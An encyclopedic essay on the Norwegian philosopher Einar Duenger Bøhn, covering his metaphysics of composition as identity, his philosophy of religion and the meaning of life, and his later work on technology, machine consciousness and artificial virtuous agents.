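# Einar Duenger Bøhn: from the metaphysics of identity to the philosophy of technology

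## Education, academic posts and public role

Einar Duenger Bøhn (born 1977) is a Norwegian philosopher and a professor at the University of Agder in Kristiansand. In English he usually publishes as Einar Duenger Bohn. He became known for defending the thesis that a whole is identical with all its parts taken together. This thesis belongs to metaphysics, the study of what exists and what it is like in the most general terms. His work has since moved towards technology and artificial intelligence. In Norway he also writes and broadcasts for people with no training in philosophy.

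Bøhn's early work is in mereology, the formal study of how parts relate to wholes. Mereologists use logic to work out principles, for example that if a finger is part of a hand and the hand is part of a body, then the finger is part of the body. A "proper" part is any part other than the whole itself. Composition is the relation between a whole and all its parts taken together. A head, a torso, two arms and two legs jointly compose a body, but no single limb does so by itself. Much of Bøhn's metaphysics builds on this idea that parts compose a whole jointly.

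His later work belongs partly to machine ethics, the study of how to build artificial systems that make morally good decisions, as distinct from the ethics of how people use machines. In *Skeptical about conscious machines*, a University of Agder news article about one of his books, Bøhn describes the aim as a system that can take different interests into account instead of pursuing a single goal. He suspects that the philosophical difficulty is greater than the technical one. Nobody quite knows what morality is, so it is hard to say which data and algorithms would teach it to a computer.

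### Oslo, Amherst and Oslo again

Bøhn took his master's degree in philosophy at the University of Oslo in 2004 and his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2009, according to *Einar Duenger Bohn*, an author profile in Studia Humana, a journal that published one of his articles. The profile lists Jonathan Schaffer as his supervisor, as does *Einar D. Bohn*, an entry in Academic Tree, a user-edited family tree of researchers.

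Schaffer, Bøhn's former supervisor, is an American metaphysician who revived the old debate over whether the world is fundamentally one thing or many. Bøhn's dissertation, *Composition as Identity* (2009), argued that composition is a relation of identity and ended by applying that claim to this debate. In 2012 Bøhn published an article in which he called Schaffer's three main arguments unsound.

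He immediately returned to Oslo, where he was a postdoctoral fellow from 2009 to 2011 and an assistant professor from 2011. According to Studia Humana, he specialised at that stage in metaphysics, philosophy of science, philosophy of religion and philosophical logic. Bøhn and Maliks (2018) wrote *Leder*, the editorial for that year's first issue of *Norsk Filosofisk Tidsskrift*, the Norwegian journal of philosophy.

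The exact date of Bøhn's move to Agder is not known, but he was there by 23 August 2019, when his Agder staff page was consulted for *Bøhn, Einar Duenger*, a record in IxTheo, a German library catalogue for theology and religious studies. The earliest dated description of him as a professor is from 2020, in *Einar Bøhn*, a profile by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), where he is a research associate. The profile also mentions his membership of CAIR, Agder's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. UMass's list of jobs held by its doctoral graduates gives the Oslo fellowship as his first job and also lists a tenured post at Agder.

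### The post at Agder

Bøhn belongs to the Department of Religion, Philosophy and History, which offers master's and doctoral programmes. *Department of Religion, Philosophy and History*, a page on the philosophers' networking site PhilPeople, lists nine regular faculty members and one graduate student, but may leave out staff who have no profile there. Bøhn teaches philosophy in the department, according to The Cave of Apelles' notes to a podcast episode with him, *Einar Duenger Bøhn on Aristotle’s Tëchne, Objective Values*. He told the university that he hoped students and readers from other fields would read his *Teknologiens filosofi* ("The Philosophy of Technology").

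His PhilPeople profile shows that his interests have broadened since his Oslo years. His specialities still include metaphysics and philosophy of religion, but now also include philosophy of mind, meta-ethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true), applied ethics and the philosophy of artificial intelligence.

Bøhn is still involved with the subject of his doctorate. He edits the PhilPapers category "Composition as Identity", which covers the thesis he is best known for defending. PhilPapers is an online index that many philosophers use to find literature, and its category editors decide which works belong in their categories and keep them in order.

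### *Meningen med livet*

In 2019 Bøhn published *God and Abstract Objects* with Cambridge University Press and a popular book, *Meningen med livet* ("The Meaning of Life"), with the Norwegian publisher Spartacus. In the popular book, he argues mainly that the potential for improvement gives life meaning. He explained the argument in English in a conversation with Jan-Ove Tuv on The Cave of Apelles, a podcast devoted to classical figurative painting. The programme's producer, Nerdrum, wrote up the conversation at length in *Hard work tends to be ignored when it comes to this concept*.

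Bøhn begins by narrowing the question to why a person should go on living. He is not asking what caused human beings to exist or what anyone intended by creating them. An answer must be a reason for carrying on, which a story about origins is not.

He then turns to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a rock up a hill for ever and watch it roll down again each time. Philosophers have long treated the myth as a picture of pointless labour and asked how much an ordinary life resembles it. Bøhn asks what one would have to add to Sisyphus' life to make it meaningful.

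Bøhn thinks that neither happiness nor morality is the meaning of life. His example is Vincent van Gogh, whom he describes as not very happy and not very moral, but who had a reason to get up in the morning because he was obsessed with improving his paintings. Sisyphus, by contrast, has no room for improvement, since his thousandth climb will be no better than his first. An audience member objected that pride in one's achievements leads to happiness, so happiness is the meaning of life after all. Bøhn replied that we can imagine cases where a person has one without the other, which is enough to show that meaning and happiness are different things.

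Bøhn holds that meaning in this sense is objective. People's feelings about what is meaningful differ and can be mistaken, and he says that some of his own as a teenager were wrong. He compares meaning with a parent's love for a child, which is a relation to another person and sometimes requires the parent to go out of his way for the child's benefit. A meaningful project likewise draws attention away from oneself and towards the thing one is trying to improve. He concludes that meaning is a real justification for doing something, and remains one even when it conflicts with tradition, happiness, morality or the need for money.

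His quarrel with modernism in art also comes from this. Painters need a standard to improve. They can get a portrait wrong when they measure it against Rembrandt, but they have much less to go on when the public asks only whether the picture is "interesting". Bøhn draws on Aristotle's notion of *techne*, skill in making things, which comes in degrees. One carpenter builds a sound house because he has learned how, while a better one also knows the principles behind each thing he does. Bøhn thinks a culture bent on provocation and originality loses this kind of skill, and he compares the modernist attitude to being a teenager. He suspects that the Renaissance lived up to the potential for meaning better than our own time does, though he thinks the potential is the same in every age.

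The argument explains Sisyphus's case better than it explains meaning in every life. Van Gogh's case, if Bøhn describes it correctly, shows that a life can have a point without much happiness or virtue, but it leaves open whether happiness could be the point of someone else's life. Although we can imagine happiness and meaning separately, happiness could still be one source of meaning. The podcast's notes give the thesis in its strong form, that only the potential for improvement can give life meaning, and these examples are not enough to support it.

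An exchange with Tuv raises a harder problem. Tuv objected that painters of archetypal images, the kind that people of any culture recognise, are not trying to improve the human condition. Bøhn answered that it is enough that they can improve the way they paint such images. This answers the objection about painters, but Sisyphus could presumably get better at pushing too, by finding a better grip or a smoother line up the hill. If this counts as improvement, his labour is not meaningless and the myth no longer illustrates the thesis. Otherwise, Bøhn needs to say which improvements matter and why. His remark that a meaningful project is bigger than the person pursuing it looks like the start of an answer, but it is not obvious why this would include getting better at painting and exclude getting better at pushing rocks.

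### Equal pay per hour

In 2020 Bøhn published "Equal Pay for All (Per Hour Worked)", a chapter in political philosophy on the proposal that everyone should earn the same amount for an hour's work, whatever the work is. The abstract in FIT FORTHEM's *Einar Duenger Bohn*, a listing of his research by an alliance of European universities, calls this an extreme form of egalitarianism. Bøhn explains the idea and the reasons for it, replies to objections, and concludes that it has more in its favour than one might at first think, which is a much weaker claim than that a government should adopt it.

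The words in brackets in the title matter because equal pay per hour is not equal income. Someone who works sixty hours a week would still earn twice as much as someone who works thirty. The scheme therefore avoids the crudest objection about incentives, that nobody would bother to work more than the minimum. A narrower objection is that if a surgeon and a cloakroom attendant earn the same per hour, wages no longer give anyone a reason to take on the long training or the heavier responsibility. A defender could count the years of training as paid working hours, or could argue that demanding work has attractions of its own. The second reply would suit Bøhn, who wrote *Meningen med livet* and told Tuv that an activity can be worth doing for its meaning even when it brings in no money. It would be less convincing for jobs that are both unpleasant and hard to get better at.

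### Column, radio and podcasts

PRIO reports that by 2020 Bøhn was regularly giving popular talks and writing a newspaper column, and often appeared on *Verdibørsen*, a programme about ethics and ideas on the national radio channel P2.

His podcasts mostly consist of reading a difficult author slowly with someone else. In *Kristopher og Einar leser Nietzsche* ("Kristopher and Einar Read Nietzsche"), he and the artist and entertainer Kristopher Schau work through Friedrich Nietzsche's collected writings and ask whether they still have any explosive force. The series' Podnews directory entry shows an average rating of 4.9 from 453 listeners. He is very probably also the "Einar" who earlier read the Bible with the philosopher Ole Martin Moen. *Articles in Norwegian*, Moen's list of his own press coverage, includes two articles from 2022 about "Ole Martin and Einar", and one of the headlines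 calls them "the philosophy professors". According to the headlines, several thousand people listened to the pair's Bible readings every week.

Bøhn returned to The Cave of Apelles to host a conversation with Tuv about *The Birth of Tragedy*, Nietzsche's book on the Apollonian side of human beings, which seeks order and form, and the Dionysian side, which seeks intoxication. The publisher Cappelen Damm also lists a title by Bøhn, *Nerdrum som oppdrager* ("Nerdrum as Educator"), on its page for *Arne Næss*, a biography of another philosopher. The title echoes Nietzsche's essay "Schopenhauer as Educator", replacing Schopenhauer with the Norwegian figurative painter Odd Nerdrum.

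A newer book, *Kunsten å tenke sammen* ("The Art of Thinking Together"), drew a more critical response from at least one reviewer. Thomas Torgersen Bråttum complains that Bøhn has too little to offer on how individuals should cope with the constant flow of information, in a review introduced by Flåten and Holst-Pedersen, the editors of the journal *Filosofisk supplement*. In 2024 Bøhn sat on the editorial council of Wonderful World, a Nordic festival of philosophy and science, according to the festival's newspaper, *WW24 festivalavis*. That year's programme included debates, lectures, stand-up comedy, sea bathing and a "disagreement bar".

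## Wholes, parts and identity: the metaphysics of 2009 to 2020

Bøhn made his name with composition as identity, the thesis that a whole is identical to its parts taken together, though not to any one of them. He stated it compactly in *Unrestricted Composition as Identity*, a 2014 chapter published five years after his dissertation. There he describes a whole and its parts as the same thing under two modes of presentation, or ways of picking it out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus, and in Bøhn's view "my body" and "my arms, legs, head and torso" pick out one thing in much the same way.

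He turns this into a definition:

xx compose y =df xx = y

The doubled letter, taken from plural logic, stands for several things at once without treating them as one set. Logicians ordinarily put the identity sign between two singular terms or two plural ones, but Bøhn also allows a plural term on one side and a singular term on the other. He holds that composition is identity, which is a stronger claim than that things compose a whole if and only if they are identical with it, since two different relations might hold between exactly the same things. The definition also gives him parthood, since x is a part of y if x and some things together compose y. He therefore needs no undefined notion of part, and he counts this in the thesis's favour.

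### Many parts, one whole

The main objection is that the parts are many and the whole is one. By Leibniz's Law, identical things share all their properties. Bøhn's limbs, counting his head and torso, are six in number and his body is not, so it seems they cannot be identical with it.

Bøhn replies with an example from the German logician Gottlob Frege. Someone can hold a single thing in her hand and truly call it one deck and fifty-two cards. Frege concluded that numbers belong to concepts, but Bøhn concludes that things have a number only relative to a concept. The thing in her hand is one relative to the concept *deck of cards* and fifty-two relative to *card*. Likewise, the body is one relative to *body* and six relative to *limb*, and the same is true of the limbs. These counts don't contradict each other, just as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

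He extends the treatment to every property that depends on how one divides a thing up. Mass is not such a property, because the deck weighs the same however one divides it. Bøhn also excludes identity, and calls relative identity "worse than death".

The hardest case is the phrase "is one of", which plural logic cannot do without. Byeong-uk Yi imagines that Tom and Jerry compose something, Genie. If composition is identity, Genie is Tom and Jerry. Genie is trivially one of Genie, so by Leibniz's Law Genie should be one of Tom and Jerry, which is false. In *Mereology and Identity*, their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Carrara and Lando (2020) set out the general problem, known as Collapse: anything that is part of a whole is one of whatever things compose it. A molecule in a deck of cards would have to be one of the cards. Bøhn answers that "is one of" also holds relative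 to a concept. On his view, "Genie is one of Genie" and "Genie is one of Tom and Jerry" involve different concepts, so the second does not follow from the first by Leibniz's Law.

This relies heavily on concepts. If they were ideas in people's heads, how many things there are would depend on how people think. Bøhn addresses this in "Composition as identity: pushing forward" (2019), where he aims to show how the thesis can be true, not that it is true. As Carrara and Lando report, he follows Frege in treating concepts as functions from objects to truth values. The concept *chair* yields "true" for chairs and "false" for everything else, whether or not anyone thinks about chairs. He also holds that his side has already answered the objections from Leibniz's Law and that the debate should move on.

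Carrara and Lando find this optimistic. They ask how a function that yields only "true" or "false" can also yield a number such as fifty-two. Answering that the number is how many parts of the thing fall under the concept risks circularity, because Bøhn defines parts through an identity between many things and one, and he needs the account of number to make that identity intelligible.

### Bricker's moderate version

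Phillip Bricker, a metaphysician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, shares much of Bøhn's picture. In *Composition as a Kind of Identity*, he holds that a deck and its cards are the same portion of reality and that any things at all compose something. But he denies that Leibniz's Law holds for composition, and he sees no need to explain away the fact that the cards are fifty-two in number while the deck is not. He takes composition to be one kind of identity, and the ordinary relation that each thing has to itself to be another.

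Bricker compares insisting on Leibniz's Law for every kind of identity to a mistake people made about numbers before Georg Cantor's work on infinity. They believed that adding a member to a collection always makes it more numerous, which is true only of finite collections.

Bricker also argues that making "is one of" relative does not save Leibniz's Law. Suppose that whether the ace of spades is one of the cards depends on a slicing, a way of dividing the deck. The ace is one of them relative to the slicing into fifty-two cards, but not relative to the slicing that leaves the deck whole. If a slicing is just the things it yields, the two slicings are the cards and the deck, which are supposed to be identical, so Leibniz's Law fails again. Treating slicings as sets would avoid this, but set membership would then replace plural logic. This approach would also fail for pluralities that do not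 form a set, such as all the sets.

Bricker says in a note that Bøhn's version faces the same difficulty. Bøhn could reply that he relativises to concepts, and that the concept *card* is not the concept *deck* even if the cards are the deck. But Bricker could then repeat his complaint about sets. If the concept alone divides the deck into cards, "is one of the cards" means little more than "falls under the concept *card*".

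In a note to *Composition as Identity and Plural Cantor's Theorem* (2016), Bøhn grants that Bricker avoids the awkward task of sorting relative properties from the rest, but thinks that Bricker ends up with a much weaker thesis that is harder to see as coherent. Claudio Calosi, a critic of both the strong thesis and its uses, argues in *Failure or Boredom* (2018) that strong composition as identity either loses some of the usual principles of identity or applies only to the dull case in which a thing composes itself.

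### Any things whatever

Bøhn thinks that the main virtue of his thesis is that it entails unrestricted composition, also called universalism. On this view any things whatever compose some further thing, so there is an object made up of his heart and the sun. His derivation in the 2014 chapter is short:

1. Everything is identical with itself.
2. So any things, xx, are identical with themselves: xx = xx.
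3. So there is something, y, with which they are identical: xx = y.
4. So, by the definition of composition, xx compose y.

The logic of identity holds necessarily, so Bøhn concludes that unrestricted composition does too.

The controversial step is from 2 to 3, which the metaphysician Ted Sider calls "the dodgy move". Three things can together surround a fourth even though none of them surrounds it alone. Similarly, Peter van Inwagen objects that someone who accepts that a, b and c exist has not thereby accepted a fourth thing that they compose.

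Bøhn answers by distinguishing two senses of "object". In the thick sense, an object belongs to some more or less natural sort, such as cats or electrons. In the thin sense, an object is just something, however arbitrarily it is put together. The words "a, b and c" must refer to something if they refer at all, and this something surrounds the fourth thing. He thinks his critics rely on the thick sense and so either change the subject or beg the question.

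But a critic can object without relying on natural sorts. She can agree that "a, b and c" refers, but say that it refers to three things, not one. Bøhn's thin sense rules this out only because it lets a singular term refer to whatever a plural term refers to, which is close to the point in dispute. So the derivation is more convincing as an account of what his thesis involves than as a reason for an outsider to accept unrestricted composition. Bøhn himself says he is arguing only about his own version of the thesis.

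The distinction also lets him offer his opponents a compromise. Suppose that the only perfectly natural objects are quarks and that quarks have no proper parts. Any quarks would still compose something, but that thing would not be a quark. Bøhn and someone who says that natural objects have no proper parts could then both be right.

### Junky worlds

In 2009, the year of his dissertation, Bøhn published "An argument against the necessity of unrestricted composition" in the journal *Analysis*. The paper relies on the idea of a junky world, in which everything is a proper part of something else. An example would be a world that contains only finite stretches of an endless road and whatever any finite number of those stretches compose. Every object in that world is a proper part of a longer one, and the endless road is not one of the objects.

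Suppose that unrestricted composition is true in a junky world. Then all the things in that world compose something, U, and each of them is part of U. Since the world is junky, U is also a proper part of something else, V. But V is one of the things in the world, so V is part of U. U and V would then be distinct things that are parts of each other, which the standard principles of mereology rule out. So unrestricted composition is false in junky worlds, and if such a world is possible, unrestricted composition is not necessarily true.

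Calosi (2021), in *On the Contingency of Universalism*, quotes three reasons from Bøhn's 2010 rejoinder for thinking that a junky world is possible: such worlds are conceivable, they are logically consistent, and serious thinkers have defended their possibility. Bøhn takes these together as good evidence until someone explains it away, and he does not think opponents can simply reply that unrestricted composition is necessary. Another 2009 paper, "Must there be a top level?", defends the stronger possibility of a world in which everything both is and has a proper part.

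The reasons are suggestive but not decisive, since philosophers can conceive of and defend things that turn out to be impossible. One argument against junk comes from David Lewis's account of possible worlds, in which a world is a whole that includes everything in it, so every world has a largest object. Sanson (2016), in *Worlds Enough for Junk*, resists an argument of this kind by rethinking how possibilities relate to worlds.

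Other critics accept junk and weaken the principle of composition. Smith, in *Gunky Objects, Junky Worlds, and Weak Mereological Universalism*, proposes that any two objects compose something. This principle holds in the world of the endless road, where any two objects compose another finite one, without implying that some object contains everything. Aaron Cotnoir defends Bøhn's claim that junk and unrestricted composition are incompatible in *Universalism and junk*. Calosi objects that, given m partless objects, Smith's principle yields exactly 2ᵐ − 1 objects in all, which is always an odd number. Anyone who thinks that a world could contain just two things must therefore deny that even the weaker principle is necessarily true.

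### A conflict between the arguments

Bøhn's argument from junk conflicts with his dissertation, *Composition as Identity*. There he argues that composition as identity implies, and so can explain, the logical necessity of classical mereology, the standard theory of parts and wholes. A junky world would violate one of that theory's axioms, unrestricted composition. So if such a world is possible, the axiom is not necessary, and composition as identity, as Bøhn understands it, is false.

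The dissertation and the article on junk date from the same year, so he did not simply move from one view to the other. He defended the article in 2010. In the 2014 chapter he again derives the necessity of unrestricted composition, and says that having a necessary answer to the question of when things compose something counts heavily in favour of composition as identity. He does not discuss junky worlds there or list the *Analysis* article in the bibliography.

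The chapter comes closest to the issue in a note, where he suggests that his distinction between what exists and what belongs to a natural sort may partly explain why philosophers are puzzled about whether truths about composition are necessary. He thinks that which sorts are natural can vary from world to world, but that the logic of identity is the same in every world. He does not apply this to junk, however, and a junky world has no largest object, whether of a natural sort or not.

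Another 2014 article, "From Hume's Dictum Via Submergence to Composition as Identity or Mereological Nihilism", departs further from the 2009 argument. Hume's Dictum is the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Bøhn argues that a version of it leads to incoherence unless either composition is identity or nihilism is true, meaning that nothing has proper parts. Neither option allows a junky world. In the 2014 chapter he assumes that the remaining problems for composition as identity have solutions, and does not say whether he would give up that thesis or the possibility of junk.

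### Counting wholes and pluralities

In a 2016 paper, Bøhn uses composition as identity to challenge the plural version of Cantor's theorem. According to this theorem, whenever there are at least two things, there are more selections, or sub-pluralities, of them than there are things. Two people, for example, give three selections: the first person, the second, and both together. In general, n things give 2ⁿ − 1 selections, because each thing can be in or out and we leave out the empty selection.

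Bøhn's counterexample has two atoms (objects without proper parts), a and b, and the whole f that they compose. There should be seven selections from these three things: a; b; f; a and b; a and f; b and f; and all three. But if composition is identity, a and b *are* f, so listing a alongside f adds nothing, because f already includes a. Every selection except a alone and b alone coincides with f. That leaves three selections, which Bøhn can match one-to-one with the three things.

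Three atoms yield seven wholes: the three atoms themselves, three pairs and one whole made of all three. These seven wholes yield 2⁷ − 1 = 127 pluralities. By Bøhn's reasoning, any two pluralities that cover the same atoms are the same thing, so the 127 reduce to seven.

| Atoms covered | Pluralities of wholes | Distinct things, given composition as identity |
|---|---:|---:|
| One atom | 3 | 3 |
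| Two atoms | 15 | 3 |
| All three atoms | 109 | 1 |
| Total | 127 | 7 |

For instance, atom a and the pair bc together cover the same atoms as the pairs ab and bc. Both pluralities are identical with the largest whole.

Bøhn accepts that the theorem still holds for the three atoms alone, which have no parts in common and give seven selections. He holds that it fails when someone counts a whole in addition to its parts, which in his view is counting the same thing twice. He also concedes that the failure depends on the concepts in use. In his two-atom example, one can describe the last of the three remaining selections as f or as a and b. Only the description as f gives the contradiction he needs, although by his thesis both descriptions pick out the same thing.

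He then applies the result to an argument by John Hawthorne and Gabriel Uzquiano about how many point-sized objects could occupy the same place. Any particular limit looks arbitrary, so perhaps there could be as many as there are infinite cardinal numbers, which they treat as the largest size there is. But by Cantor's theorem there would be more wholes made of those points than points, and so more things than the largest size allows. Hawthorne and Uzquiano use versions of this argument against modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and against necessitism, the view that necessarily everything exists necessarily. Bøhn replies that the wholes are not things in addition to the points. He thinks this gives anyone who accepts modal realism or necessitism a reason to accept composition as identity.

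This reply depends more on his ban on double counting than on the failure of Cantor's theorem. Distinct points do not overlap, so by his own account the theorem still holds for them. He must therefore deny that the wholes add to the number of things there are.

### God, minds and norms

Bøhn had already applied the same idea to the Christian doctrine of the Trinity. In "The Logic of the Trinity" (2011), he asks how a single God can also be three distinct persons. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he answers that this is an ordinary identity between one thing and many, as when one pair of shoes is identical with two shoes. The proposal explains how God could be both one and three without breaking the laws of identity. It fits less easily with the traditional claim that each of the three persons is God, since neither shoe on its own is a pair.

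His other work in philosophy of religion does not always support traditional theism. In 2012 he argued that Anselm's conception of God as that than which nothing greater can be thought is incoherent, because for any great being there could be a greater one. But in 2018 he defended "divine foundationalism", the thesis that God is the source of everything apart from God. Abstract objects such as numbers are a difficulty for this thesis, because many philosophers think that they exist necessarily and have no source. His short book *God and Abstract Objects* (2019) addresses this problem.

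In "Panpsychism, The Combination Problem, and Plural Collective Properties" (2019), Bøhn turned to consciousness. Panpsychism is the view that the fundamental things in the world are conscious. Its best-known difficulty, the combination problem, is to explain how the tiny experiences of countless particles could add up to the single experience of a person. Bøhn appeals to properties that things have collectively, such as surrounding a building, which several people can do together although none of them does it alone. If particles can have a conscious property together in the same way, a person's experience need not be a sum of smaller experiences.

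Composition as identity would fit this well, because the person and the particles would be the same thing, so the experience would not have to pass from them to her. But a panpsychist would still have to explain why the particles in a brain share an experience while the particles in a table presumably do not, since collections can differ in which collective properties they have.

Bøhn reaches a similarly surprising conclusion about value in "Normativity all the way down" (2018). Normative properties are properties such as being good or being a reason to act. He argues for a "trickling down principle": if something has a metaphysically basic normative property, and that thing has a ground (something in virtue of which it exists), then the ground has the property too. Suppose that badness is basic and that a pain is bad. If the pain is grounded in brain activity, that activity is also bad,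 and so is whatever grounds it. Bøhn calls the resulting view pannormism. In another 2018 paper, "Indefinitely Descending Ground", he argues that such chains of grounds need not end, in which case normative properties would have no lowest level either. Someone who cannot accept that particles are bad could conclude instead that badness is not basic.

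## The turn to technology, 2019 to 2023

The earliest clear signs of Bøhn's interest in technology date from 2020. In January 2020 the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) began a four-year project on military AI, with Bøhn as an outside member. His PRIO profile from that year lists the philosophy of technology among his current fields and includes a book on the subject planned for 2021. By then he was also a member of CAIR.

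No known source explains why he turned to technology. He told the University of Agder that he wanted to write a book he felt was missing from the shelves, but this explains the book better than the change of subject. He also continued to write about metaphysics. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists his 2022 review, "Gjør metafysikk greit igjen!" ("Make Metaphysics OK Again!"), of a book by Armen Avanessian. His own book on technology is subtitled *Metafysiske problemstillinger* ("Metaphysical Problems").

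### Military AI at PRIO

The PRIO project, led by Gregory Reichberg and funded by the Research Council of Norway, ran until December 2023. According to PRIO's project page, *Warring with Machines*, the project aimed to develop an ethical framework for AI in physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning. It focused mainly on the soldiers and officers who serve alongside the machines. As software takes over tasks from people, it becomes harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. The project approached this problem through virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from a person's character instead of from rules or consequences.

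Bøhn's role was to contribute to the ethical and philosophical parts of the project. In October 2020 he attended its first philosophy seminar. PRIO reports that the participants discussed bias in AI and how human and AI conduct in conflict differ ethically. CAIR was one of the project's partner institutions.

### *Teknologiens filosofi*

Bøhn dates his book to 2021, while its reviewers give 2022. Its six chapters cover technology, information, artificial intelligence, artificial persons, artificial life, and technology that might take us beyond our present nature. He told the university that he mostly lets readers decide what is right and wrong, because so many books on ethics and technology already exist.

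The book treats the history of technology as a history of growing autonomy. Bøhn (2024) summarises the idea in *Kan generativ kunstig intelligens opplyse og danne oss?*, an essay on generative AI and education that refers back to the book. He writes that technology consists of implemented techniques that solve concrete problems for us. People first had tools, then machines, which are more independent than other tools, and then AI. He uses "autonomy" to mean something like the ability to keep going and work things out unaided. A chess program that finds its own moves has some autonomy in this sense, even though it did not choose to play chess.

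In the chapter on information, Bøhn asks what information is and whether reality is anything more than information. He uses "informationism" for the view that reality is only information. He also asks whether reality is a simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*. This is a different idea, because a simulated world would depend on a computer outside it, while an informationist thinks that nothing underlies the information.

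The long chapter on AI covers AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation; and John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. People outside the room think he understands the language. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. The chapter then turns to artificial morality, including the Moral Turing Test, which Bøhn later defended in *The Moral Turing Test*, and to artificial consciousness.

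Next, Bøhn distinguishes persons from human beings, which leaves room to ask whether a machine could become a person. One of the philosophers he discusses, Harry Frankfurt, held that persons have desires about their own desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. If this is what makes someone a person, the definition does not require a human body.

The final chapter asks whether we can improve human beings, or even nature. Bøhn also considers whether technology develops in a way that nobody can control, and discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. A technology could therefore spread even if everyone would prefer a world without it.

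### The actor and the robot cat

Bøhn opens the book with his black cat, Selina. A robot cat that looked and behaved just like her would need no food or litter tray, and he could turn it off when he went away for the weekend. He still prefers Selina. He told the university that we need a companion that feels the way we feel, and that an imitation cannot replace something real.

This assumes that the robot cat feels nothing. Bøhn supports the assumption by pointing out that a great actor who plays Hamlet does not become Hamlet. Likewise, he says, there is no reason to think that what people call artificial consciousness is consciousness. The argument seems to be that a machine can imitate the outward signs of a mental state without being in that state, so the signs alone are no reason to think it is conscious.

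The comparison works best when we already know why a machine produces the signs. An actor weeps because the script calls for it, and a chatbot trained on human writing may talk about its feelings because people do. Selina's behaviour has no such explanation. She also has a nervous system and an evolutionary history much like ours, so Bøhn can trust her behaviour and distrust the robot's without contradiction.

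But this shows only that we lack a reason to believe in machine consciousness, not that it is impossible. University of Agder's *It's easier said than done to teach ethics and morality*, a version of the same interview that the university paid to publish on a science news site, puts his view more strongly, stating that much of what gives human beings value cannot be recreated in machines. If this value depends on consciousness, the stronger claim requires an argument that no machine could be conscious. The comparison with Hamlet does not supply one, because the actor has a mind of his own even if he does not feel Hamlet's grief.

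A machine that copied how a brain works, and not just how a person behaves, would be a harder case. David Chalmers, whom Bøhn discusses in the chapter, has argued that if surgeons replaced someone's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job, her experience would stay the same. Anyone who rejects this has to explain when her consciousness would fade or vanish, and why she would not notice. The comparison with an actor helps little here, because the chips would not be playing a role.

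Bøhn ends the book's discussion of artificial consciousness by asking whether consciousness is fundamental, as panpsychists hold, which connects the book to his 2019 paper on panpsychism. If panpsychists are right, the particles in a computer are already conscious, and the open question is whether they share a single experience. We might learn little about that from the computer's outward behaviour.

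Mortensen (2023) criticized the book's treatment of consciousness in *Bevissthetsmetafysikkens elendighet* ("The Poverty of the Metaphysics of Consciousness"), a thirteen-page review in *Agora*, a Norwegian journal of metaphysical speculation. The title recalls *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Karl Marx's attack on Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Judging by the title, Mortensen objects to a whole way of doing philosophy of mind, not only to Bøhn's version. Bøhn does not appear to have published a reply.

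*Norsk Filosofisk Tidsskrift* published another review, *Einar Duenger Bøhn* (2023), that September. The same double issue contained Bøhn's own article "Kan datamaskiner tenke?" ("Can Computers Think?"). Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper on machine intelligence with this question, then replaced it with the test now named after him. Whether computers can think is a different question from whether they are conscious. If thinking means solving problems, a computer could think without feeling anything, and the comparison with Hamlet would not count against it, but if thinking requires understanding, Searle's argument becomes relevant. Bøhn's 2024 essay describes AI as digital systems that solve complex problems, mainly through statistics and categorisation, a definition that does not require them to be conscious.

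### Artificial virtuous agents

PRIO's project was about the virtues people need when they work with machines. At CAIR, Bøhn and four colleagues asked whether machines themselves could have virtues. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train such machines, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper in 2023. Ajay Vishwanath is the first and corresponding author, so the paper does not represent Bøhn's views alone.

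An artificial virtuous agent is an AI system trained to show a stable disposition, such as bravery or honesty, defined for its task. A search-and-rescue robot, for example, would count as brave if it struck the right balance between risk and caution, even if it felt no fear. Bøhn and his co-authors set aside consciousness and moral agency, and say that artificial virtues differ from human ones. Bøhn can therefore work on machines that act morally even though he doubts that they are conscious.

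Most earlier work in machine ethics relied on rules or on utility, partly because both are easy to program. The paper argues that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that an agent that maximises total utility may sacrifice a few people to benefit many. It suggests that virtue ethics fits machine learning better. Aristotle thought that people become virtuous through practice and that the young lack practical wisdom because they lack experience. He also thought that virtue is a matter of degree, with bravery between cowardice and recklessness. A learning system likewise improves with experience and can adjust how far it goes in either direction.

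They aim only for a system that behaves as well as we do in a given context, not a "morally perfect god", and they take no position on whether morality is relative or absolute. They accept that developers will sometimes be wrong about the right choice, but say that this is true of everything people make.

The authors are less convincing when they classify their agent. James Moor, a philosopher of computing, distinguished implicit ethical agents, such as an aeroplane's autopilot, from explicit ones, which have ethical knowledge and reason with it. The authors grant that Moor would probably call their agent implicit, but they call it explicit because it can learn to be moral from experience. Yet an agent can learn to refuse bribes without reasoning about honesty. The authors say that their agent would not understand what family or compassion is, and does not need to.

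### *Papers, Please*

The authors suggest role-playing games as a training ground. Their main example is *Papers, Please* (2013), in which the player is an immigration officer in the fictional country of Arstotzka. The officer earns money for each traveller he processes correctly and is fined for mistakes. He needs the money for rent, food and heating, and if he runs short his family falls ill and may die. Some travellers offer bribes, and some are spies working to overthrow a corrupt government.

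In many games, the developer scripts moral dilemmas as scenes in which the player has to choose between two evils. The dilemmas in *Papers, Please* are systemic, meaning that they grow out of a task the player repeats. The officer may process around thirty travellers before a spy tests his loyalty, and by then his savings and his family's health depend on what he has already done. Letting in one traveller illegally may seem harmless at the time but affect how the game ends. One drawback is that a player may make many such choices before noticing that he faces a moral problem.

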